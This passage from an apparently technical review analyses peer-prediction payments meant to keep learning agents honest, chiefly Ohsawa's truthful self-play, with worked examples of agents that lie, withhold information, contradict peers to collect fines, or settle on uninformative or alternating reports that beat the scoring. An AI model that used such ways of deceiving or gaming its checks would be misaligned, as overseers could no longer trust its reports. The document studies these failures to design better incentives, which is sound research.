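The order of messages matters for the same reason. Tian's theorem requires agents to report simultaneously, before seeing each other's current reports. If B spoke first and honestly reported seeing nothing, A would know that a lie was safe. Over many steps, simultaneous messages give only partial protection, because honest messages at one step reveal what each agent knew a moment ago. An agent can use them to identify a companion that cannot check its next message, and this becomes easier as the others report more honestly.

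### Silence and very small lies

Ohsawa's proof gives the agents only two words. If they could also say nothing, and silence carried no fine, an informed A could keep quiet. An uninformed B would then guess at random and be wrong half the time, so A would gain (1 − λ)(1 − c)/2, half as much as from a lie, and no value of β would deter it. If confirmed messages earned a bonus, instead of contradicted ones being fined, a silent agent would miss out on the bonus, but an agent that saw nothing would be tempted to make something up. The logarithmic score from the previous section avoids both problems, because it rewards admitting ignorance more than guessing, and reporting a real sighting more than either.

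Very harsh penalties can also push senders towards silence. *Truth and Deception* (2026), which models senders who lose utility when they lie, considers penalty structures that leave the sender with unbounded losses in equilibrium. It concludes that such a sender would probably refuse to communicate if it could.

When a message can take many possible values, the smallest lies are the hardest to deter, as they are with forecasts. Tian proves this for private information that varies continuously. If the gain from a small lie is proportional to the lie's size, no finite multiple of a quadratic score can remove the incentive to lie. The score loss shrinks with the square of the lie's size, so the gain is always larger when the lie is small enough.

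In the game with the biased sender, suppose the receiver believes the number it hears, the sender wants the receiver to overestimate by b, and a report that is off by h lowers the sender's score by wh². The sender's payoff is −(h − b)² − wh², which is highest at h = b/(1 + w), so the exaggeration shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. With b = 0.12, a weight w of 9 reduces the exaggeration from 0.12 to 0.012, and a weight of 99 reduces it to 0.0012.

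Coarser messages restore a finite threshold. If the sender must name one of a row of cells of width d, the smallest lie is a shift by one cell, and the weight must exceed 2b/d − 1 to deter it. For b = 0.12, the threshold is 3.8 with cells of width 0.05 and 23 with cells of width 0.01. More precise reports therefore require a heavier penalty, unless the designer accepts small distortions.

### The verifier earns money by disagreeing

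Ohsawa wants the payments between agents to sum to zero so that they do not change the total reward. With two agents, this means that the fine for A's lie goes to B. The proof of the threshold covers only A's choice of message and treats B's guess as fixed. But B's guess determines whether A is fined, and B receives the fine. Ohsawa's training rule uses the combined reward, including fines, to adjust the probabilities of both actions and messages. B can therefore learn to contradict A's messages to collect the fines.

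Ohsawa does not calculate how strong this temptation is, but the payoffs of the coin game are enough to do it. Suppose informed senders are honest and B has seen nothing. If B follows A's message, it collects no fine. If B guesses the opposite, it collects β for certain. What B loses depends on whether A saw the coin:

- With probability λ, A saw it. Following the message would have earned B a reward of c, and opposing it earns −1, so B loses 1 + c.
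- With probability 1 − λ, A sent a random bit. Opposing it is then as good as following it, and B loses nothing on average.

Contradicting every message therefore gains β and loses λ(1 + c). If the fines also train the guesses, β has to satisfy two conditions at once:

(1 − c)(1 − λ)/λ < β < λ(1 + c).

For c = 0.5, the limits are:

| λ | β must exceed | β must stay below | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|
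| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.15 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 1.35 | 0.056 to 1.35 |

The range is empty whenever λ is below about 0.43. With c = 0.9 it opens at about 0.20, and with c = 0.1 only at about 0.58. (This assumes that B chooses its guess without remembering which random bit it sent, as in Ohsawa's set-up. If B could remember, it could pick better moments to disagree, and the upper limit at c = λ = 0.5 would drop from 0.75 to 0.625.)

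A penalty above the upper limit can make messages honest without raising the agents' total reward. For example, when β = 1 and c = λ = 0.5, uninformed agents do the opposite of what they hear. Informed senders still tell the truth, and they have even more reason to, because "heads" now sends an uninformed companion to tails and earns the sender 1 before the fine. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Every informed agent's message is true, but the total reward is 0.3125, the same as when they lied. A researcher who tracked only the share of honest messages would miss this and wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked.

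Noisy observations can leave no penalty that works. Suppose that looking at the coin gives a signal that is right 80% of the time, as in the previous section's example. An informed companion now contradicts 32% of honest messages and 68% of lies, so when the companion is informed, a lie adds only 0.36β to the expected fine. The gain from lying is also smaller, because the liar may itself be wrong, so with c = λ = 0.5 the lower limit rises only from 0.5 to 0.56. The upper limit falls further, from 0.75 to 0.5, because ignoring advice does less harm when the advice is less reliable. No penalty then satisfies both conditions. If signals are right 90% of the time, a narrow range from 0.55 to 0.63 remains.

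Tian's general theorem does not cover a fine that B can collect by guessing differently. The theorem requires a peer score that is independent of the agent's own action and leaves everyone's later behaviour unchanged, and this fine meets neither requirement.

### Taking the fine away from the verifier

The simplest remedy is to give the fine to a third agent, as in the three-agent scheme from the previous section. B then gains nothing by contradicting A, so the upper limit disappears and only Ohsawa's threshold remains.

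Spreading the fine over the whole group does not always reduce what a verifier can gain by contradicting messages. In Ohsawa's general method for n agents, the verifier receives only 1/(n − 1) of each sender's fine, but one guess can contradict several messages. If all of B's companions say "heads" and B guesses tails, B collects a share from each of them, and the shares add up to one full fine. B's main reason not to do this is that a side named by many companions is more likely to be right.

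With only two agents, the designer can collect the fine and discard it instead of giving it to the other agent. The payments then no longer sum to zero, and uninformed senders lose money whenever an informed partner contradicts their random bits. At c = λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6, the pair loses 0.15 on average, which reduces honest agents' earnings from 0.81 to 0.66, still more than they get by ignoring each other. Adding a message for "I saw nothing" that carries no fine would avoid this loss, but it would also let agents profit from silence again.

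Another remedy is to keep the payments the same but use them to train only the messages. The task reward alone then trains the guesses, so B cannot learn from the fines it collects. This separation may be imperfect in self-play, where both signals update one shared network.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, use this kind of separation for language models. Each agent sees part of a table that rates four options on five attributes, and the agents have to find the option with the highest total. The training program divides each message into parts and credits the words that state a rating according to how much that rating helps the listeners identify the best option. It scores each agent's private answer separately, by how well the answer fits the information the agent has. The program itself compares each statement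 with what the speaker has seen or heard and deducts 0.04 for a fabricated rating, and no other agent receives the deducted amount.

Such a small fine can work there because the agents gain nothing by fabricating. An unsupported statement never earns a positive information reward, even if it is correct, and the agents do not compete. The experiment therefore shows that separate training signals are practical, but it does not test whether they deter a sender that profits from lying. The method also needs a program that has access to the table. Training raised the average scores of all three models on all seven collaboration tasks that they had not trained on. It did not reduce withholding, which an analysis of the conversations found in 18.5% of cases before training and 18.7% after.

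A designer who can sometimes look up the truth can also supplement the peer check with spot checks. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the designer independently checks one message in ten. A lie then has a 19% chance of being detected, and the required fine falls from 4.5 to about 2.4. With spot checks alone, at c = λ = 0.5 and a fine of 0.6, the designer would have to check more than 42% of messages, whereas a peer check whose fines go to a third agent would need no outside checks.

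This does not contradict the theorem of Gao and colleagues that plain spot checks can require less access to the truth than spot checks combined with peer prediction. As Xu and colleagues restate it, the theorem covers peer-prediction schemes under which all agents would prefer an equilibrium without effort to the honest one if effort were free and nobody checked. It does not cover the coin game, where both agents earn more when both are honest.

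### A market where detected lies still pay

*Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement* (Shao, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar threshold for software agents that trade electricity between households. Buyers and sellers submit bids, and the market computes who trades with whom. Its payment rule would make honest bids optimal if the market always found the best set of trades. A small computer on the local grid can't do that in time, so the market uses trades worth at least a fraction α of the best total. If no single trader affects the total by more than C, a false bid can gain at most (1 − α)C.

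The operator detects a false bid with probability ρ and immediately imposes a penalty Π. Honest bidding is an equilibrium if

Π > (1 − α)C/ρ.

The penalty must exceed 0.4 if a market achieves 80% of the best total, C = 1, and detection succeeds half of the time.

The formula divides by the chance of detection, as Ohsawa's does, but it lacks the factor for the chance of escaping. The trader keeps the profit from a false bid even if the operator detects it. In the coin game a lie that meets an informed companion earns nothing to begin with. For a lie worth 0.5, the two cases compare as follows:

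| Chance of detection | Penalty if detected lies still pay | Penalty if only undetected lies pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.056 |

The difference is always 0.5, the value of the lie. It hardly matters when detection is rare, but it amounts to a factor of ten when detection is nearly certain.

Shao and colleagues then trained twelve trading agents by reinforcement learning in a simulated market. With a fixed penalty, more than 90% of bids were honest when α was 0.8 or higher, and the agents learned to misreport when it was 0.6 or lower. The change came around 0.7, where results varied widely between runs. Near that boundary, half the baseline penalty failed to stop misreporting, and twice the baseline reliably produced honest bids. The smallest penalty that worked fell almost linearly as α rose, as the formula predicts.

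This is good evidence that learning agents respond to the size of a penalty roughly as the theory predicts. It supports the formula's numerator better than its denominator, the chance of detection, which none of the four sets of experiments varied. The operator in the simulation compares each bid with the trader's true valuation, which a peer could not do. It also ignores deviations below a tolerance, so small lies count as honest.

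### Choosing which claims to check

In the coin game, λ depends on what the companion happened to see. In *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026) let the designer choose the chance of a check and ask how few checks are enough. Their example is a home exam in which students report their own scores between 0 and 1, and the teacher can call some in for a supervised test. Honest students must never receive less than they deserve, and the lowest possible grade is −ξ.

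Their scheme gives everyone at least a minimum grade γ. It accepts any claim t above γ unless a check refutes it, and it checks such a claim with probability

(t − γ)/(t + ξ).

A student caught lying gets a grade of −ξ. This makes a liar's expected grade exactly γ, which every student can get without lying. Any scheme that makes honesty a dominant strategy and never punishes honest students must raise some undeserved grades if it checks fewer students than this one.

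With no minimum grade, γ is 0 and the checking probability q equals t/(t + ξ). Solving for the penalty gives ξ = t(1 − q)/q. This is Ohsawa's threshold, with the claim's value t in place of 1 − c and q in place of λ. The formulas agree because in both settings a liar gains only if the check misses the lie. A claim worth 0.5 that the teacher checks one time in ten needs a penalty of 4.5, as in the coin game at λ = 0.1.

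The exam scheme can check bigger claims more often, which a fixed λ can't do. If the maximum penalty is 1, the teacher must check claims of 0.5 a third of the time and claims of 1 half the time. The teacher can also check less often by accepting some inflation in grades. For the distribution of American SAT scores, with no penalty beyond a grade of zero, checking 20% of students is enough if the teacher accepts grades that are on average up to 5% of the scale too high.

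All this assumes that a check reveals the student's true competence. If honest students can have a bad day, a fixed penalty for any mismatch punishes them too. For that case, Meir and colleagues return to proper scoring rules, which don't treat any single result as proof of a lie. In their simplest scheme, if a student claims an average of t, the teacher checks them with probability t. Unchecked students get t + 1/4, and checked students get 2s − 3/4, where s is the score on the supervised test. For a student whose true average is m, the expected grade is 1/4 + 2tm − t², which is highest when t equals m.

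Tolerating noise in this way requires many more checks. If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scheme checks half of all students and gives grades that are on average 1/12 too high. If checks were perfectly reliable, the teacher would need to check only about 11% of students, with the same maximum penalty and grades still 1/12 too high on average.

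## Truthful self-play: the training method and its results

Unlike the coin game, a hunt with three hunters and twenty steps has far too many cases to solve by hand. A designer has to let the agents learn and hope that the payments make them honest. Ohsawa's method, truthful self-play, adds peer-prediction payments to an ordinary training loop. *Unbiased Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2021) presented a first version, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published the revised paper in 2023.

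### One step of training

In self-play, all agents are copies of one neural network. Each copy has its own observations and its own memory, but all of them share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An agent's memory, or internal state, is a list of 64 numbers. At every step, each agent does the following:

1. It observes its surroundings.
2. It updates its internal state h to take in the observation.
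3. It produces a message z, also a list of 64 numbers, and sends it.
4. It receives the other agents' messages and updates its state again.
5. It acts and receives its reward from the task.

The training program then takes over:

6. It scores each message by how well the message predicts what the other agents just did.
7. It subtracts the average, so that the payments sum to zero.
8. It adjusts the shared weights, counting each payment β times as heavily as the task reward.

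The network itself makes the forecasts for the scoring. Because messages and states have the same format, the program can feed agent i's message into the part of the network that chooses actions, as if the message were a state. The output is a probability for each possible action. The program looks up the probability of the action that agent j actually took and takes its logarithm:

ℓᵢⱼ = log π(aⱼ | zᵢ)

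Here π is the policy, aⱼ is j's action and zᵢ is i's message. The policy replaces the calculation that Miller and colleagues' central scorer had to make.

Ohsawa calls the payments imaginary rewards because the paper writes the task reward as the real part of a complex number and the payment as the imaginary part. The complex number is only notation, since training updates the weights using the task reward plus β times the payment. The update rule is a policy gradient, a standard method from 1992. The agents choose their actions and messages partly at random, and the rule makes each choice more likely in proportion to the reward that came with it.

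### Three hunters and their payments

The scores form a matrix L with one row per sender and one column per verifier. The diagonal is zero because no agent checks itself. If Sᵢ is the sum of row i, agent i receives

Yᵢ = Sᵢ − (S₁ + … + Sₙ)/n.

In matrix form, the payments are ΔL**1** with Δ = E − **11**ᵀ/n, where E is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of ones. Higher scores are better here, as before, whereas the paper's appendix uses a loss, −log π, and subtracts it. The appendix also multiplies Δ by n, which makes every payment n times as large. With twenty agents, a β of 10 in the appendix's formula has the same effect as a β of 200 in the formula above, so anyone repeating the experiments would need to know which formula the code used.

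Suppose three hunters can only go east or west, and the prey is in the east. Hunters A and C have seen it, but B has not. A and B send their true states, from which the network forecasts a move east with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. C lies, and its message gives a forecast of 0.1. All three then go east.

| Sender | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | Total | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
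| A | 0 | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.211 | +1.857 |
| B | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 | −1.386 | +0.681 |
| C | −2.303 | −2.303 | 0 | −4.605 | −2.538 |

If C had been honest, it would have received +0.392, so the lie cost it 2.930, before multiplying by β.

But B heard one message for each side and could just as easily have gone west. A's message would then have predicted C's move but not B's, and C's message would have predicted B's move but not A's. A and C would both have received a payment of −0.341, even though A was honest and C lied. If B picks a side at random, lying still leaves C worse off by 1.83 on average, so C keeps an incentive to be honest, though a weaker one.

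C also profits from the damage to A. When B believes C, A's total falls by 2.197, and C receives a third of that amount. In the three-agent ring described earlier, no agent settled a score that its report could affect. Here, verifiers read the messages before they act, so a lie can lower the scores of honest agents too.

### Shared weights in place of a common prior

Ohsawa relies on the shared weights for the common prior that peer prediction needs. Two copies of one network choose their actions with the same probabilities when they are in the same state, so an honest message shows what any copy would do in the sender's position.

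The verifier, however, is usually in a different location. A hunter's state must include its own location, because the hunter needs this to walk towards a reported cell. Suppose A is west of the prey, C is east of it, and both know where it is. The network forecasts a move east from A's honest message, but C moves west. A would have scored higher with a false message that made the network forecast a move west.

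Ohsawa's proof does not account for this. It calculates the expected score by drawing the verifier's action from what the network would do in the sender's state. This works if both agents should do the same thing, as in the coin game, where both want to name the same side. But when hunters approach the prey from different directions, the forecast required by Bayes' rule is the probability of each of C's moves given what A knows, averaged over the places where C might be. A separate network could learn to make such forecasts, but truthful self-play does not include one.

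Agents with separately trained networks don't even share a message format. The 64 numbers in one network's memory have no meaning in another's, so feeding A's message into C's policy would produce an arbitrary forecast. The agents would need a shared language and a scorer that had learned how each of them behaves. They might also disagree about base rates, which can make false reports score higher than honest ones. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, identifies the assumption of a shared prior as the biggest barrier to practical use.

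### The convergence theorem

According to Ohsawa's main theorem, truthful self-play converges to the global optimum in any game with partial observation and communication. The only condition is that β exceeds the largest ratio of task reward gained to peer score lost from a change in the messages. Ohsawa first argues that the payments make honest messages optimal, and then that they leave the rest of the training undisturbed, so that self-play reaches the highest total reward.

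In May 2022, Ohsawa withdrew the original manuscript with the comment "Several mathematical flaws found", and posted a revised version that October. The published proof still has serious gaps.

One gap concerns baselines. A baseline is an amount that a policy-gradient method adds to or subtracts from the reward to make learning steadier, and it must not depend on the choice that the agent has just made. Suppose an agent tells the truth half the time. After an honest message, the rule changes its tendency to be honest by 0.5 times the payment, and after a lie by −0.5 times the payment. Two payment schemes then have these effects:

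- If the agent gets 1 whatever it sends, the average change is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. This is a baseline, and the agent learns nothing from it.
- If the agent gets 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie, the average change is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The agent becomes more honest, although its average payment is again zero.

Ohsawa infers in the proof that the payments meet the baseline condition because they average zero. But payments that met this condition would leave the expected update unchanged, so they could not stop agents that had learned to lie from lying.

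Each agent's payments also may not average zero. Ohsawa infers that they do because the payments sum to zero across agents, but that is a different property. If all three hunters in the example are honest, A and C receive +0.392 each and B receives −0.784, because B knows less. Over a long run of self-play, each copy may be the badly informed one equally often, in which case its payments average zero. A learning curve in the paper shows an average imaginary reward of zero, but subtracting the mean guarantees that result even if every agent lies, so the curve is not evidence of honesty.

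The proof also needs the training objective to be strictly concave, which means that it has the shape of a single hill and climbing always leads to the top. The expected logarithmic score does have this shape as a function of the forecast, but training changes the network's weights, and the forecast depends on them in complicated ways. Even a network with two weights can break the pattern. Suppose it forecasts rain with probability

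p = 1/(1 + e^(−uv)),

where u and v are the weights, and the true probability is 70%. The best forecast requires uv to be about 0.85. Setting both weights to 0.92 achieves this, and so does setting both to −0.92. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are zero, the forecast is 50% and the score is lower. A single hill cannot have a dip between two equally high peaks. The slope at the midpoint is also zero, so training that started exactly there would never leave.

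It may also be impossible to satisfy the condition on β. By Tian's result on small lies, the ratio of gain to loss can grow without limit when information varies continuously. An agent that can choose any 64 real numbers can easily tell small lies. Ohsawa chose β by trial and did not report the ratio for any benchmark, so it is unclear whether any of them met the theorem's condition.

Honest messages are not always enough to achieve the best total reward either. In a prisoner's dilemma where both players see everything, neither has anything to lie about, but each still gains by defecting. Anyone stating a theorem about every game with communication would have to exclude such cases or explain how the payments produce cooperation.

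A policy gradient gives the direction of improvement at the current weights, but there is no general guarantee about where following it will lead. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves convergence to honesty, but for much simpler learners, so the evidence for neural networks has to come from the experiments.

### Withholding rather than lying

Ohsawa trained a network called IC3Net, which Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar designed for agents with partly conflicting goals and described in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018). At each step, an IC3Net agent either opens a gate and sends its internal state unchanged, or closes the gate and sends zeros. It can therefore hide what it knows but cannot misstate it. Each agent receives the average of the other agents' messages.

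Ohsawa writes that the imaginary reward is the only change self-play needs, and mentions IC3Net's "information-hiding gate". The experiments therefore seem to test whether peer prediction stops agents from withholding information, which is narrower than testing whether it stops them from lying. The measure of honesty, the share of steps at which an agent's message equals its internal state, fits this reading, because two lists of 64 real numbers would almost never be equal if the network composed messages freely.

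Agents in the hunt do learn to withhold information. Singh and colleagues varied the reward for catching the prey and measured how often the agents opened their communication gates. When each additional hunter at the prey raised everyone's reward, the hunters communicated almost all the time. When each additional hunter lowered it, they rarely communicated, and they stopped once they had reached the prey. The researchers also trained the prey, rewarding it for every step it remained free, and it learned to keep its gate closed in every version of the game.

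Peer prediction gives agents a reason to open the gate. When an agent sends zeros, the program has to forecast the others' moves from a blank state, which should usually be less accurate than forecasting from a real one. But a designer who controls the network can instead fix the gate open. Singh and colleagues did this in their traffic task, and they suggest it for cooperative tasks in general because it also speeds up training.

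Ohsawa's results for the hunt do not include an IC3Net with its gate fixed open, so they do not show whether the payments do better than this simple remedy. The closest comparison is CommNet, an older network without a gate. But in Singh and colleagues' experiments, CommNet agents also trained on the team's average reward instead of their own, so CommNet differs from IC3Net in two ways. If Ohsawa also fixed the gate open in the traffic experiments, every message there was honest from the start, and the payments could not have improved performance by making agents share more.

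### Results in seven tasks

The tests used three kinds of task:

- **Hunts.** Three hunters search a grid of 5 × 5 cells, or five hunters search one of 10 × 10.
- **Traffic.** Cars with limited sight accelerate or brake on their way through junctions. Each car loses 0.05 per step and 1 in a collision. Five cars cross two one-way streets, ten use roads with two lanes and can turn, and twenty drive through a network with four junctions.
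- **StarCraft.** In a search task in this strategy game, ten medics look for one enemy medic. In a combat task, ten marines fight three stronger enemies called zealots.

Ohsawa ran each experiment three times. The next table shows the mean and standard deviation of the total loss for IC3Net with and without the payments. The total loss is the agents' combined reward with the minus sign removed, so lower is better. The last column shows whether the ranges within one standard deviation of the means overlap.

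| Task | Self-play | Truthful self-play | Reduction in loss | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt, 3 hunters | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.14 | 33% | No |
| Hunt, 5 hunters | 2.44 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.21 | 4% | Yes |
| Traffic, 5 cars | 4.35 ± 0.72 | 3.93 ± 1.46 | 10% | Yes |
| Traffic, 10 cars | 17.54 ± 6.44 | 12.83 ± 2.50 | 27% | Yes |
| Traffic, 20 cars | 216.31 ± 131.7 | 132.60 ± 17.91 | 39% | Yes |
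| StarCraft search | 2.276 ± 1.427 | 1.364 ± 0.107 | 40% | Yes |
| StarCraft combat | 3.815 ± 0.392 | 1.717 ± 1.548 | 55% | No |

Truthful self-play had the lower average loss in all seven tasks. If the two methods were equally good and the tasks independent, this would happen by chance once in 128 times. The individual differences are much less certain. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gives a p-value of about 0.04 for the three-hunter task and about 0.14 for combat, despite the large reduction there. Random variation across three runs could easily explain the other five differences.

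The search for a good β also favoured the new method. Ohsawa tried four values, kept the best one, and did not tune the other settings. Even if all four values were no better than ordinary self-play, the best of four three-run averages would still beat the ordinary average by about 0.6 standard deviations on the task used to choose β. In the five tasks with overlapping ranges, the improvements are 0.5 to 0.8 of the baseline's standard deviation. The paper lists a single β of 10 for all tasks, so such luck is unlikely to explain all five improvements, but it could explain some of them.

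The StarCraft improvements are measured against a weak baseline. CommNet did better than ordinary IC3Net in both tasks, with losses of 1.592 ± 0.169 in the search and 3.202 ± 1.382 in combat, and its ranges overlap with those of truthful self-play. Singh and colleagues, who ran each task five times, had found the reverse in the search task, where IC3Net agents found the enemy in 64% of searches and CommNet agents in 9%. The two were about equal in combat. Ohsawa attributes IC3Net's poor results to its gate. In this version of the search, the medics that find the enemy split the reward, so they have more reason to hide what they know. This incentive would explain the reversal and make the task a suitable test of peer prediction, but ordinary IC3Net's loss varied so much between runs that its average means little.

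Ohsawa described the results as state of the art as of 2023. The comparison covered CommNet from 2016, IC3Net from 2018 and a basic recurrent network without messages. The basic network did worst in all five hunt and traffic tasks, with a loss of 1.92 for three hunters and 820 for twenty cars. Communication mattered in these tasks, and most of the improvement over the basic network came from IC3Net itself.

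### Did honesty cause the improvement?

Ohsawa shows a learning curve for honesty only for the hunt with three hunters, where honesty is higher with truthful self-play than without it. Reward also improved most clearly in this task, so the evidence that payments lead to honest messages, and that honest messages lead to better hunting, comes from one small grid. In the other six tasks, the reported results show only that the total reward rose.

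*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recommends measuring two things before concluding that agents have learned to communicate: whether messages depend on the sender's private information, and whether the receivers' actions depend on the messages. The honesty curve addresses only the first. Replacing some messages with random ones and checking whether the receivers act differently would test the second directly.

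The payments could also have improved performance without making anyone more honest. With more than two agents, a verifier still gains by contradicting messages, as in the coin game. Each agent earns more for an action that the other agents' messages make look unlikely. This works much like the exploration bonuses researchers often add to make agents try unfamiliar actions. A comparison with self-play plus a curiosity bonus would have helped to separate the two explanations. The paper lists this comparison, but its result tables have no row for it.

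At β = 10, this side effect should have been large enough to ruin the hunt. If the messages of a hunter's two companions both forecast a move east with probability 0.9, the hunter raises its payment by 1.46 by going west instead, or by about 15 after multiplying by β. The task reward for reaching the prey is at most 1. Hunters trained exactly by the published algorithm should therefore have learned to move unpredictably. But they hunted better, which suggests that the code differed from the published algorithm, perhaps by using the payments to train only the messages. We can't tell from the published curves, because they don't show how often hunters acted against honest messages.

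### Replications and later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, although one would require fairly modest resources. The public code for IC3Net includes all three kinds of task and the commands for running them. Singh and colleagues trained their agents on the hunt and traffic tasks in under 12 hours on 16 processor cores. Ohsawa used 120 processors for three days.

Some of the settings would need clarification first. Ohsawa lists an episode length of 20 steps. Twenty cars that each lose at most 1.05 per step could lose no more than 420 in total over an episode of that length, but two of the networks in the twenty-car task have average losses of 464 and 820. The episodes must have been longer, or the scores must use a different scale. The public IC3Net settings give the hardest traffic task 80 steps, which would allow losses of up to 1,680.

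A replication could also answer the questions the original left open. It could let the network compose its messages freely, so that agents can lie as well as withhold information. It could also add a version with the gate fixed open. Training the actions on task reward alone would remove the incentive to contradict messages. Ten or twenty runs per task would show which improvements are real.

Later research on learning agents has mostly used other methods to get useful messages. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) combines communication with contracts in which one agent pays another. It finds that the price of information is higher when the receiver can observe little for itself, which is also when peer prediction works worst.

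An older alternative rewards agents for the causal influence of their messages on others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that this reward cannot start communication with a listener that ignores messages, because every message then has zero influence. A peer score can still reward honesty in that case, as long as the listener's actions reflect its own observations. Such a listener is also a better verifier than one that responds to messages, because a sender cannot influence it to confirm a lie.

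*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* both apply peer prediction to language models, a new use for the method. The latter uses the scores as a training reward. Different language models do not share weights, so this work needs another way to make one model's answer predict another's.

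## Shared codes and empty messages that also score well

Peer prediction can reward strategies other than honesty, and some of them score higher. In the coin example, where each signal is right 80% of the time, two honest agents average −0.627 each under the logarithmic rule. Two agents that always report "heads" score −0.386 each because their reports always match, and neither can raise its score by changing strategy alone.

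This is an uninformative equilibrium, meaning that the reports do not depend on what the agents observed. Schoenebeck and Yu note that Miller and colleagues' mechanism can reward such reports more than honest ones. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for two agents, one task and two possible signals. In that setting, changing the scoring rule does not help, because every scheme that uses only the agents' reports and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with a higher reward. Agents that always give the same report never disagree, while honest agents sometimes do because their signals differ.

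Experiments have had mixed results on how often people fall into such habits. Shnayder and colleagues call one 2014 study compelling evidence that the problem is real, but they also cite another from the same year in which it did not appear. The second study gave participants many possible answers, which made it harder for them to settle on one.

Payments that sum to zero remove the extra income, but saying "heads" is still an equilibrium. Only the task reward then gives agents a reason to be honest instead.

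### Charging for agreement across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to make constant reports worthless by using several similar tasks. Their method, now usually called correlated agreement, works like this for three coin flips:

1. The scorer picks one flip at random and pays both agents 1 if their reports on it agree.
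2. It deducts 1 if the first agent's report on the second flip agrees with the second agent's report on the third.

The flips are unrelated, so the deduction measures how often the two agents would agree without looking at the same coin. The average payments are:

| First agent | Second agent | Agreement, same flip | Agreement, different flips | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
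| Always "heads" | Always "heads" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always "heads" | Honest | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reverses its signal | Reverses its signal | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Reverses its signal | Honest | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

(A formula in Dasgupta and Ghosh's paper gives 0.09 for honest agents because it drops a factor of 2.)

Constant reports are still an equilibrium, since an agent whose partner always reports "heads" earns zero whatever it does, but they now earn less than honesty. Shnayder and colleagues call a mechanism strongly truthful if no pair of strategies earns more on average than mutual honesty, and only a relabelling shared by both agents earns as much. Correlated agreement meets this definition when there are two possible signals and the agents' signals match more often than chance. The fourth row of the table shows the exception the definition allows, a flipped code in which all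 agents swap the meanings of the two reports.

The agents must not know which flips the scorer will use for the deduction, or they could agree on the first flip, deliberately disagree on the others, and score 1 every time. They also must not see the tasks in the same order. If both alternate "heads" and "tails" over ten flips, and the scorer averages the deduction over all pairs of different flips, as Kong and colleagues do, they score 0.56 without looking at a coin. This is three times the score of honest agents. Shnayder and colleagues prevent this by giving each agent the tasks in its own random order, which reduces the average score for alternating to zero.

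### Answers that resemble each other

Plain agreement can reward vagueness when there are more than two possible answers. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of people labelling photographs of apes, monkeys and leopards. Suppose each animal appears in a third of the photographs, and labellers always recognise a leopard but confuse apes and monkeys 40% of the time. Honest labellers agree on 68% of photographs, and their labels for different photographs agree a third of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.35. If both labellers say "monkey" for apes and monkeys alike, they always agree on the same photograph and agree on different ones 56% of the time, so they earn 0.44.

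Shnayder and colleagues correct this by paying for every pair of labels that occurs together more often than chance. "Ape" and "monkey" then count as a match, so honest labellers earn 0.44, the same as those who merge the two labels. The mechanism is therefore only informed truthful, meaning that no strategy earns more than honesty and reports that ignore the signals earn strictly less.

Such overlaps are common. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave each other on 104 questions. Plain agreement was strongly truthful for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. The corrected version was strongly truthful for roughly half of all questions, leaving aside some unusual relabellings. A hunter naming one of several neighbouring cells is in a similar position to a student choosing between a 3 and a 4.

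### Paying for mutual information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) explains why these schemes work. It proposes paying each agent the mutual information between its report and its partner's, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. An agent that lies, guesses or merges answers is processing its signal, and processing cannot increase the information the signal carries about anything else. Honesty therefore always earns at least as much as any other strategy.

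For the coin, the mutual information between two honest reports is 0.066, using natural logarithms. If one agent replaces half of its reports with random bits, this falls to 0.016. If either agent always says "heads", it is zero.

The figure of 0.066 is also the gap between the honest agents' logarithmic score, −0.627, and the −0.693 that a forecaster would get by always announcing 50%. Miller and colleagues' score therefore rewards information, but only while the scorer is right about how the agents behave. When both agents always say "heads", a forecaster could predict the verifier's report without the sender's, so the sender's report adds no information. The scorer still treats the verifier's report as uncertain and rewards the match.

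Correlated agreement rewards agents using a different measure of mutual information, based on how far the frequencies of pairs of reports differ from what they would be if the reports were unrelated. It takes this baseline from the reports themselves, so the baseline also changes when the agents' reporting habits change.

Estimating mutual information usually takes many tasks, because it depends on long-run frequencies. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that needs only twice as many tasks as there are possible answers. For a coin, that means four flips, which the scorer divides into two pairs. For each pair, it makes a 2 × 2 table of how often each combination of reports occurred and calculates the determinant:

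(both "heads") × (both "tails") − (first "heads", second "tails") × (first "tails", second "heads")

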